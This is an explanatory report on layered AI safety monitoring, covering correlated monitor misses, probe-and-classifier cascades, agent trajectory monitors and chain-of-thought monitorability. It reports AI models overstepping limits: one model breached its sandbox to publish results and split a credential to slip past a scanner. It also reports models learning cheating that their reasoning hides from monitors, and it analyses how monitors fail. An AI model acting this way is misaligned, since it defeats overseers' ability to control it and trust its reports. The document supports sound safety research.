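The table also shows the effect of adding a third monitor that misses 10% of harmful outputs. The calculations assume that the correlation comes from shared blind spots, so all the monitors reach the same verdict on a fraction r of harmful outputs and work independently on the rest.

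| Correlation between misses | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 2.8% | 2.1% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 5.05% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

When monitors' misses correlate at 0.5, a third monitor of the same kind barely helps, and adding more would never bring the joint miss rate below 5%. Replacing the second monitor with one whose misses correlate at 0.2 with the first's would lower that rate to 2.8%. A third monitor can help more under other patterns of correlation, so developers should measure how often all the monitors miss the same error, as well as comparing them in pairs.

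Speakers benefit from using both hearing and touch because hearing catches many of the voicing errors that touch misses. Two language models that read the same text may overlap much more in the errors they miss, since capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

Adding a second monitor also changes the rate of false alarms. If each monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless outputs, and these mistakes are independent, a system that blocks an output when either monitor flags it will stop 1.99% of harmless outputs. A system that requires both flags will stop only 0.01% of them. But if each monitor catches 90% of harmful outputs and their misses are also independent, requiring both flags will catch only 81% of harmful outputs (0.9 × 0.9).

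A *cascade*, in which a second monitor examines only what the first one flags, has the same weakness. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 19%. If their misses correlated at 0.5, the cascade would miss 14.5%, so overlap helps in this arrangement. Developers therefore set a low criterion for the first monitor. If it misses only 1%, the cascade misses 10.9%, and the second monitor can remove most of the extra false alarms.

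### A probe backed by a classifier

Cunningham and colleagues developed their safeguards in steps and measured each version, so their work is a good example of how checks combine. The older system had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's reply. They replaced both with a single *exchange classifier*, which reads the reply together with the request. This took 50% more computing power.

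To reduce compute, the researchers put a classifier about a third of the size in front of a newer exchange classifier. The small classifier screened all traffic and passed about 10% of it to the larger one. If running the larger classifier on an exchange takes 1 unit of compute, the cascade takes about 0.33 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.43 units on average, and the small classifier uses 77% of that. In the final system, they replaced the small classifier with an activation probe.

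| System | Computing cost, older system = 100 | Real traffic refused | Serious weaknesses found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and reply | 100 | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 attempts |
| One exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 |

The final system uses about an eighth as much compute as the cascade of two classifiers, but it refuses slightly more real traffic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 calculations per token, while a small separate classifier would need about 8 billion.

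Training a probe to work on a reply as it streams is harder than training it on finished text. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but a harmful exchange may begin the same way as a harmless one. If a probe is trained to predict the label from that shared opening, it will learn to give the opening a 50% chance of harm. To avoid this, the researchers gave more weight in training to the tokens that the probe scored as most harmful, so a low score on a harmless opening added almost nothing to the training loss.

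They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not cause a reply to be flagged as harmful. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −2, the average is about −1.4, well within the harmless range. Using both methods together gave the best results.

When the probe passes an exchange on, the system combines the two scores instead of letting the classifier overrule the probe:

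final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Suppose the system blocks any reply that scores above 0. If the probe gives 2 and the classifier −1, the final score is 0.65 and the system blocks the reply. If the probe gives 1 and the classifier −3, the final score is −0.80 and the reply goes through. A simple vote would be tied in both cases because it ignores how strong each piece of evidence is.

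Combining scores helps most when the monitors make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 exchanges in which people had tried to break the safeguards. The probe and a classifier ranked these exchanges less similarly than two classifiers did. Combining the probe with the small classifier also let fewer attacks succeed than combining two classifiers, even though the researchers had trained all of them on similar data.

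This is good evidence that a probe adds something that a second text classifier doesn't. But the r in the formula concerns only the harmful exchanges that each monitor misses, so a correlation between rankings doesn't measure it. The researchers also chose the best weights for each pair on the same data they used to test it, though this probably matters little for the probe and classifier, since equal weights did nearly as well. More importantly, the classifier in the final system checks only the exchanges that the probe scores high enough to pass on, about 5.5% of traffic, so it can't correct the probe's misses among the rest.

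Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break the final system and found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours. None found a method that could get answers to all eight test questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The numbers in the table are too small to show that the final system is the hardest to break. At the two-classifier cascade's rate, testers would expect to find 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, and they would find one or none about half the time. The results better support the conclusion that the final system is about as robust as the cascade and uses much less compute.

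Experts working outside the paid testing programme broke the two-classifier cascade completely, using automated tools and substantial effort. The review *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* compares these safeguards with a Google DeepMind system for requests about cyberattacks, where known attacks still succeeded more than 1% of the time with every method tested. The review calls probes a practical complement to other defences but notes that both systems deal with misuse by people. A model that learned during training to evade a probe would be a different problem.

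### Layers for agents

AI agents need checks that cover more than one exchange. In March 2026, OpenAI was reviewing the work of its internal coding agents after each session ended. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that a model read the agents' actions and reasoning and sent suspicious cases to people. These reviews came too late to prevent harm during the session.

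OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a harder case, involving a model built to work alone for very long periods. The model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. In one test, it had instructions to post its results only on Slack. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its *sandbox*, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then uploaded the results to a public site. Earlier models had given up when they met such a barrier.

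On another task, a scanner blocked the model from using an access credential. The model split the credential in two so that the scanner would not recognise it, and wrote in its reasoning and comments to the user that this was the purpose. Each step could look acceptable by itself. A second scanner of the same type would probably have missed the credential too, but a monitor that read the reasoning would have seen the model explicitly state what it was doing.

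OpenAI paused access to the model and added a monitor that reads the whole *trajectory*, the sequence of everything an agent does on a task. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the agent may continue. In replays of a small set of earlier incidents, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and the company judged all the missed ones low-severity.

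One of those misses was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, but it timed out before running. If the low rating depended on the timeout, the same miss could be serious next time. The replays were also inexact, because the model did not necessarily attempt the same actions again. OpenAI saw no serious evasion of its safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access, which is encouraging, although some evasions may have gone unnoticed.

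By October, the company's internal monitoring had four numbered layers, followed by a human response. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists them as follows:

- **Layer 0:** activation probes
- **Layer 1:** a model-based reviewer
- **Layer 2:** an investigative agent
- **Layer 3:** automated investigation

The order suggests a cascade, starting with the least resource-intensive check. If each layer examines only what the previous one passes on, later layers can't catch what the probes miss, however good the investigators are. A route into the later layers that doesn't depend on the probes would reduce this risk. For example, the reviewer could also read a random sample of sessions the probes scored as safe.

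OpenAI tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits current internal traffic, and has testers try to defeat it. The audits matter because the recorded incidents don't include any that nobody detected. A monitor could catch every recorded incident and still miss the same kinds of incidents as the monitors used to compile the record.

### Long records and busy reviewers

A speaker's checks weaken when the load is highest, but a separate AI monitor has no close counterpart to the direct competition that delays a speaker. A classifier doesn't lose computing power when the generator has a harder task, and a probe computes the same weighted sum either way. A developer may still give each check less time when traffic is heavy. We should expect this to cause more misses, because Guan and colleagues found that monitors did better with more time to reason.

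Long tasks create another kind of load because false alarms add up over many actions, as they do over repeated checks of one reply. Suppose a monitor scores each action separately, and scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centered on 0 for sound actions and 4 for harmful ones. If the monitor flags every score above 3.09, it flags 0.1% of sound actions by mistake and catches 82% of harmful ones. In a session of ten sound actions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 1%.

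In a session of 2,000 actions, the same criterion would produce at least one false alarm 86% of the time. Returning to 1% would require raising the criterion to about 4.42, which would reduce the hit rate to 34%. The monitor would still distinguish harmful actions from sound ones as well as before, but the stricter criterion needed for a longer session would make it miss most of the harmful ones. Scores within a real session are not independent, so the drop may be smaller. A monitor that reads the whole trajectory can avoid part of the problem by combining evidence from several actions, as a person would after seeing both halves of the credential.

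A monitor that reads the whole record at once could have other problems, such as losing track of an early clue. The comparison of probes and classifiers by Cunningham and colleagues doesn't show whether this happens in long records, because they cut their test exchanges to at most 20,000 tokens. To measure the effect, a developer could plant the same harmful action in records of 10,000, 100,000 and a million tokens, vary its position, and compare hit rates at the same false-alarm rate per record. If the hit rate fell only when the clues were far apart, the monitor would need a better way to connect them. If it fell even for a single obvious action, reading the record in shorter pieces might be enough.

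Investigators already face records much longer than this. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, describe METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and about 1.2 million fragments of files from an unsanctioned message board. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65 working years to read them.

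METR used AI agents for much of the analysis and spent roughly $400,000 on them. Its investigators repeatedly had to ask OpenAI for more capacity, and their limit rose from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. Under the same assumption about length, this cut the time for one reading of the transcripts from 65 minutes to under seven. Faster reading did not make the results trustworthy. METR described its agents as often unreliable, and Hall and Thompson report that the investigators still doubted at the end whether the AI had given them a true account.

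Human reviewers can become overloaded much sooner. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of harmful sessions and a team can read 200 flags a day. On a day with 150 flags, the team can read them all and see 90% of the harmful sessions. If an incident raises the number to 1,000 and the team picks flags at random, it will see only 18%, even though the monitor is working as well as before. Reading the highest-scoring flags first would help if the worst sessions score highest. The monitor could also pause suspicious sessions until somebody has time to look, but then every false alarm interrupts someone's work. OpenAI made the first version of its trajectory safeguards deliberately conservative and has since been tuning them to interrupt users less often.

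## How a generator changes under checking and training

Checking can change a generator as well as its output. A speaker who keeps hearing her vowels come out wrong will start to pronounce them differently, and a model trained on a monitor's verdicts will behave differently. A monitor that worked well before the training may work badly afterwards.

### Speaking with an altered voice

Researchers can alter a speaker's voice electronically and play it back to her as she talks. Sreedhar and Daliri (2026), in *The complex impact of auditory error direction, magnitude, and exposure*, did this with 30 young adults who read "hep", "head" and "heck" aloud. In one word out of six, a computer shifted the vowel and played the word through the speaker's earphones about 18 milliseconds late. It shifted the vowel of "head" towards that of "had" in one session and towards a sound outside the normal range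 in the other. The sessions were at least a week apart. Each speaker heard 42 altered words at each of three shift sizes in each session, 252 in total.

The researchers wanted to separate corrections within a word from changes to the next word. Speakers need 100 to 200 milliseconds to start correcting a sound they hear, so the first 100 milliseconds of a vowel reflect how they planned it. The researchers measured correction by comparing the start of an altered vowel with a stretch 300 milliseconds later. They measured adaptation by comparing the starts of the normal words immediately before and after an altered one.

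Speakers adapted after hearing a single altered word. The DIVA model predicts this, because in it each correction also updates the stored motor programme. The effect must be small, since an earlier experiment from the same laboratory had not detected it, although a pooled analysis of six studies with 131 participants had found it.

More surprisingly, speakers generally shifted their vowels towards that of "hid", whichever way the computer had shifted them. The part of a response that cancels an error is

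cancelled error = size of response × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the response and the change that would undo the error. When the computer made "head" sound like "had", speakers moved in roughly the opposite direction, so θ was near 0° and nearly the whole response helped. When it used the unnatural shift, θ was about 90°. The cosine of 90° is 0, so the response cancelled almost none of the error. Sreedhar and Daliri suggest that the brain prefers certain movements and uses them even when they don't fully correct the error.

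### Accidents and concealment

These experiments provide good evidence that feedback retrains speech production, but little evidence about concealment. The speaker wants "head" to sound like "head", and her monitor helps her achieve that. To hide a plan from her own monitor, she would have to plan one word, let her internal channel check another, and then say the first. Experiments on slips and altered voices don't test whether anyone can do this.

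People who hold back taboo slips use their monitor to conceal them from the listener. The rest of the slip evidence concerns accidents. A speaker who says "darn bore" isn't trying to get it past her internal channel, so we can't infer from her detection rate how often she would catch something she was trying to hide from that channel.

An AI model, however, could learn to conceal things without intending to. Reinforcement learning makes whatever earned a high reward more likely, including reasoning that happened to leave out something a monitor would have flagged. The altered-voice experiments may be a better guide to this gradual process than to deliberate deception. Speakers' vowels changed in response to errors even when the change did not correct those errors, and training could similarly change a model's reasoning without stopping the unwanted behaviour. The analogy is limited, because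 the speakers earned no reward for satisfying an outside judge.

### Rewarding reasoning for how it looks

Suppose a model earns 1 point when its code passes a set of tests and loses 1 point when a CoT monitor flags it for cheating. Honest code passes 60% of the time and never gets flagged, so it earns 0.6 points on average. Cheating always passes. If the model writes about the cheating in its chain of thought, the monitor always flags it, and the model earns 1 − 1 = 0. If the model cheats without writing about it, and the monitor still flags a share h of those cases, the model earns

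1 − h.

Training will favour unmentioned cheating over honest work whenever 1 − h is above 0.6, or h is below 0.4. A monitor that catches 20% of unmentioned cheating would still leave that cheating worth 0.8 points. The developer would see fewer flags as training went on, while the model cheated more.

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed in 2025 that training a model directly against a chain-of-thought monitor can teach it to keep misbehaving while making the misbehaviour harder to read in its reasoning (summarised in Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026, *Monitorability Is Trainable*). *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) extends the concern to any monitor whose verdicts feed into the reward, warning that such a monitor may be useful early in training but fail to detect cheating later.

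Hu and colleagues propose a different use for the monitor's verdicts. When the monitor flags an attempt as cheating, training on that attempt changes only a designated set of the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer deletes this set after training. In experiments, the method could prevent even cheating that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. The experiments used only small models and simple monitors, so it is uncertain whether the method would work on a large model.

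A developer can also weaken the link between reasoning and behaviour without using a monitor. Many developers add a *KL penalty*, which reduces the reward when a model's text becomes too unlike what it would have written before training. In a small set of experiments, UK AISI compared two training runs in which models learned to cheat on coding tasks. The model trained with the penalty cheated while its reasoning didn't match what it did, whereas the model trained without it cheated openly. The penalty may have discouraged the model from writing reasoning about cheating because such reasoning was unusual for the original model. Two runs can't establish this, since they might have differed by chance.

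### Rewarding only the answer

As a remedy, Baker and colleagues proposed training only against monitors that see the output but not the chain of thought. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that this often fails to protect the reasoning, for two reasons.

Rewarding a model only for its answers can still change its reasoning, for two reasons. First, the same parameters produce both, so a model that learns not to mention something in its answers may stop mentioning it everywhere. Second, each piece of text depends on what came before. Clean-looking reasoning makes a clean-looking answer more likely, so rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning that led to it.

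In one experiment, researchers trained a model to factor the derivatives of polynomials and penalised it for writing the expanded derivative in its reply. For example, the derivative of x⁴ − 2x² is 4x³ − 4x when expanded and 4x(x − 1)(x + 1) when factored. The expanded form also disappeared from the model's reasoning, though they had not penalised it there. In another experiment, the prompt contained a hint with the right answer, and they penalised the model for mentioning the hint in its reply. The model kept using the hint but mentioned it much less often in its reasoning.

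The researchers had one model write the reasoning and another write the answer, so that training on the answer would not alter the parameters behind the reasoning. They also removed the part of the training update that reinforced reasoning for leading to a clean answer. In two of the three tasks, the two measures together kept the reasoning largely informative and preserved most of the models' performance. In the third, which used hints, the reasoning also stayed informative, but the reward fell almost to zero.

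Separation therefore helps, but its drawbacks may be too great for some tasks. The experiments used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, and the researchers designed the penalties so that the model needed the penalised behaviour to succeed. A company that trains a much larger model on many different tasks might see a weaker effect, or a stronger one because it trains for much longer. Anwar and colleagues cite a later study in which the effect spread to tasks that were not in the model's training.

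### Accidental grading at OpenAI and Anthropic

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its own rule against grading chains of thought. It had used a new automated system to search records of past training and found that some *graders*, language models whose scores help set the reward, could read the reasoning. This affected GPT-5.4 Thinking, GPT-5.3 mini, GPT-5.4 mini, and the Instant models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but not GPT-5.5.

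OpenAI shared a draft of its findings with Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the graders in question scored 1.5% of the training attempts for GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI ran two main tests for damage:

- It compared scores from graders that could read the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no measurable effect.
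- It tracked a monitorability score, based on Guan and colleagues' evaluations, through the affected stages of training. The score stayed fairly constant. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found the score unaffected, but did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

OpenAI concluded that the grading had caused no clear loss of monitorability, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood mostly agreed, and judged that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models.

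The remaining concern is rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the affected attempts, GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote in its reasoning that it wanted power, and that graders marked it down only in those attempts. That would be 1.5% × 0.1% = 0.0015% of all attempts, or 15 in a million (the review gives 150, apparently a multiplication error). A comparison of average scores could easily miss such a small effect. The model might still learn to leave out these statements, and its monitorability score would stay the same because the evaluations don't depend on them.

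Redwood also considers a grader that reads the reasoning and changes its verdict in 1% of cases. Two graders that can't read the reasoning might disagree in 3% of cases just because their instructions have different wording, so OpenAI's comparison would not detect the extra 1%. If the whole training run contained ten trillion tokens, which is Redwood's guess, the affected text would amount to

0.01 × 0.015 × 10,000,000,000,000 = 1.5 billion tokens.

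Redwood believes that even this small fraction could amount to more training than almost all published research has used to study how quickly reasoning becomes unmonitorable. But when OpenAI deliberately graded chains of thought in several experiments, the properties it measured didn't change much. All but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had. Redwood finds this evidence convincing for those properties, but points out that a habit of occasionally mentioning bad goals might disappear much sooner.

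Redwood puts the chance that the accident suppressed such statements at about 3%. Even if it did, a CoT monitor would probably still catch the model planning a harmful action, because the model would need to reason about the action to carry it out. The bigger problem would be that developers missed an early sign of misalignment and then trained later models on this model's outputs.

Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos Preview's chains of thought to the reward and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had exposed fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's chains of thought, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic had also exposed Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because staff were unclear about whether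 they meant to avoid doing so.

Redwood argues that Anthropic could have found the larger error by inspecting 100 random samples of what the reward system received. If 8% of samples contain the error, the chance that all 100 look normal is

0.92¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0002,

or about one in 4,000. This supports the criticism, provided that the samples represent the whole of training and the inspector knows what to look for. For the smaller error, 100 samples would have had at most a 1% chance of including an affected one, and a developer would need about 30,000 to have a 95% chance. An automatic test would work better. The developer could change the reasoning in a stored attempt, leave everything else the same, and see whether the reward changes.

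Redwood acknowledges that Anthropic did not rely heavily on readable reasoning in its risk report, so the accidents did not undermine a central safety claim. In the same article, Redwood congratulated OpenAI on apparently keeping its chains of thought out of the reward, but OpenAI later discovered that it had not done so. Outside observers evidently can't tell from a company's stated policy whether the company follows that policy in training.

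Accidental grading may also be a smaller problem than it seems. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that Claude models write out less of their reasoning than OpenAI's models mainly because Claude doesn't distinguish strongly between thinking and answering, so training on answers changes both. If he is right, Anthropic could stop all accidental grading and still have the problem that *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* describes. Redwood therefore advises campaigners and company staff not to focus too much on keeping chains of thought out of the reward.

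### Control over the reasoning

A model might also hide something by controlling its chain of thought on a particular occasion. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* (March 2026) tests this ability, which it calls *CoT controllability*. The researchers took problems from five existing benchmarks and added an instruction about the reasoning, such as to use only lowercase letters or avoid certain words. This produced more than 13,000 tasks, which they tried on 13 reasoning models.

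Controllability is the share of chains of thought that follow the instruction. For the leading models, it ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%. Models often wrote in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, but kept breaking it. Telling them that a monitor was reading raised controllability only slightly.

By contrast, a chatbot asked to answer in lowercase letters will usually do so. Developers train models extensively to shape their answers to a user's wishes, but OpenAI avoids training their reasoning this way. This may be why learning to control their answers doesn't teach models to control their reasoning, although OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why they have so little control over it. The gap is useful for monitoring because a model that can write an innocent-looking answer may still be unable to make its reasoning look innocent.

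Models find it harder to control their reasoning when it is longer. Suppose a model has to keep a subject out of ten passages of reasoning, and its success in each passage is independent of the others. If it succeeds 15.4% of the time per passage, it will keep the subject out of all ten less than once in 100 million attempts. If it succeeds 90% of the time, it will do so in 35% of attempts (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). Real passages are not independent, but the example shows why control has to become very reliable before it threatens the monitoring of long tasks. In OpenAI's tests, models became less able to control their reasoning when they thought for longer.

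Larger models had somewhat more control, while more reinforcement learning seemed to reduce it. In one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, control fell to less than a tenth of its starting value. This decline would be reassuring if it held generally, because companies are using more reinforcement learning.

The test measures how well a model obeys harmless instructions, which may be a poor guide to what it would do if it had a reason to hide something. Leaving out an incriminating plan might be easier for a model than avoiding capital letters. It might also be harder, if the model needed to write the plan down to follow it. OpenAI calls the test an early warning and has promised to publish the results for its new models.

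### Later evidence from OpenAI and the AI Security Institute

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two abilities that make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The first is chain-of-thought (CoT) controllability, which is how well a model can shape the reasoning text that a monitor reads. The second is *no-CoT capability*, which is how well a model solves problems without writing out any reasoning. A model with high no-CoT capability may not need the text that a monitor relies on.

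The researchers found that better pretraining, the first stage of training in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, improves no-CoT capability. They measured the quality of pretraining by *perplexity*,

perplexity = exp(−average ln p),

where p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. If it always gives the right token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight tokens. At 1/4, the perplexity is 4. A model with a lower perplexity has done more useful computation before each token, so it makes sense that it can also solve harder problems without writing anything down.

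This result is awkward for developers because the purpose of pretraining is to lower perplexity. A company could stop grading chains of thought without losing much, but it can hardly stop improving its base models. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, the blogger draganover (2026) collects evidence for the same relationship and asks all leading companies to publish data on it for their own models, as OpenAI has done. The evidence is a correlation across models that also differ in other ways, but the mechanism is plausible and OpenAI's study gives similar results.

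Pachocki and colleagues also found that some architectural changes improve no-CoT capability. One candidate is looping, in which a model runs its text through the same layers several times before writing the next token. According to press reports that draganover cites, GPT-6 Astra works this way.

The UK AI Security Institute reached a similar conclusion in December from its own tests of unreleased models. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that some properties oversight depends on are weakening faster than the institute had expected in May. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes without writing out any steps, compared with a limit of about six minutes for models the institute had tested before.

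That change weakens one of the main reasons for trusting a chain of thought. If the limit rises from six minutes to 40, a model no longer has to write out its reasoning for many tasks that used to require it. The estimates come from mathematics, though, and planning a harmful action in an unfamiliar computer system may require a different kind of working memory.

Recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to. They still had trouble doing this over tens of thousands of words, which is consistent with OpenAI's March findings on long reasoning. The institute tested only explicit instructions and has no figures on how often models do this in ordinary use. According to Anwar and colleagues, Google DeepMind similarly found that Gemini 4 Argon generally writes out its reasoning but can suppress information when told to.

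A developer who can no longer use the chain of thought for monitoring could monitor actions instead, but this is becoming less reliable too. In one of the institute's simulations, recent models got past an actions-only monitor more often than earlier models did. The institute still considers monitoring useful, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

In OpenAI's March study, reinforcement learning seemed to reduce CoT controllability, but the November study found that reinforcement learning can increase it. Both results could be correct, because the sharp drop in March came from a single small model trained only on mathematics, with no reward for following instructions about its reasoning. Companies train their leading models on a much wider range of tasks, some of which reward following detailed instructions. That skill might spread from the answers to the reasoning, as the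 effects of penalties on answers did. Whatever the explanation, developers can no longer assume that more reinforcement learning will make reasoning harder to control.

The November study also found that training on text written by other models can increase controllability. This adds to Redwood's concern about accidental grading, since a later model could learn a damaged style of reasoning from an earlier one even if nobody graded the later model's reasoning.

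### Training reasoning to be informative

If training can make a chain of thought less informative, it might also make one more informative. An obvious method is to reward a model whenever a monitor judges it correctly. Anwar and colleagues report that earlier researchers tried this with limited and inconsistent gains, perhaps because a verdict of right or wrong gives the model little guidance on how to change its reasoning.

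Their own method uses no monitor. It rewards reasoning that helps to predict the model's output. For each prompt, the model writes several chains of thought, each followed by an answer. The reward for one chain is

reward = (1 / length of answer) × ln(P₁ / P̄),

where P₁ is the probability of the answer given the chain that came before it, and P̄ is the average probability of the same answer across all the chains for that prompt. Suppose there are four chains, and an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain and 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 after the others. The average is 0.25, and ln(0.8 / 0.25) is about 1.16, which the formula then divides by the answer's length. If the answer were equally likely after every chain, the reward would be ln 1 = 0, because reading the chain would reveal nothing about the answer.

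A model could earn this reward by inventing a private code in which harmless words stand for particular answers. To discourage this, the researchers penalise the model for changing which answers it draws from a given chain of thought, so that words keep their existing meanings. They also cap the reward for the most informative chains, which directs training towards the least informative ones.

They tested the method on models whose reasoning had already become less informative. One was a coding model that had learned to cheat under pressure from a chain-of-thought (CoT) monitor. Another was a customer-service model that denied product defects and had learned, from documents describing a monitor, to obscure its reasoning.

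| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Coding model: attempts that cheated | 86.3% | 26.6% |
| Cheating that the monitor flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Other attempts that the monitor flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% |
| Customer-service model: cases where it denied a defect | 55.6% | 24.5% |
| Denials that the monitor flagged | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of the coding model's attempts (a cheating rate of 86.3% × a miss rate of 98.6%) to about 17% (26.6% × 62.6%), mostly because the model cheated less. Even if the monitor had still caught only 1.4% of the cheating, the figure would have fallen to 26%. The researchers explain that the model can satisfy the reward either by revealing what it does or by switching to behaviour that matches its reasoning, and the coding model mostly switched. The monitor still missed more than 60% of the cheating that remained.

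Longer reasoning doesn't explain the gain. When the researchers rewarded the coding model for writing more, its reasoning became about as long, but the monitor flagged only 3.9% of its cheating. The penalty on private codes also mattered. Without it, the monitor flagged 54.5% of cheating but also 20.1% of other attempts.

In a third test, the researchers first trained a model to reason briefly, which reduced its monitorability on difficult science questions from 3.79 to 3.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The new training recovered 56% of that loss while keeping 80% of the reduction in tokens. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. The method also helped models that had not been deliberately damaged. On one set of harmful requests, a monitor's accuracy at predicting whether a reply would be unsafe rose from 64% to 75% (averaged over safe and unsafe replies), and an activation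 probe's rose from 71% to 80%.

These results are encouraging, but they don't contradict the forecasts from OpenAI and the AI Security Institute. Anwar and colleagues worked with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters, and say that further research must establish whether the gains survive continued training and attempts at evasion, particularly as models do more without written reasoning. The formula also gives every chain of thought a score of zero if a model cheats on a task in the same way every time, whatever it writes beforehand, because P₁ then equals P̄. This training can strengthen a link between reasoning and behaviour, but it does little to make a model write about a habit that no longer depends on its reasoning.

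The method is also in tension with OpenAI's policy of keeping direct pressure off the chain of thought. Anwar and colleagues apply such pressure on purpose, and argue that it is safer than training on a monitor's verdict because it gives the model no particular monitor to evade. A developer could test this by training two copies of a model, one with the extra stage and one without, then giving both the same long run of ordinary reinforcement learning. Monitors not used in training would read both copies' reasoning at regular intervals, on tasks where the researchers could verify whether the model had cheated. If the first copy's advantage disappeared within a few hundred steps, developers would have to repeat the extra stage throughout training, and each repetition would put more pressure on the chain of thought.
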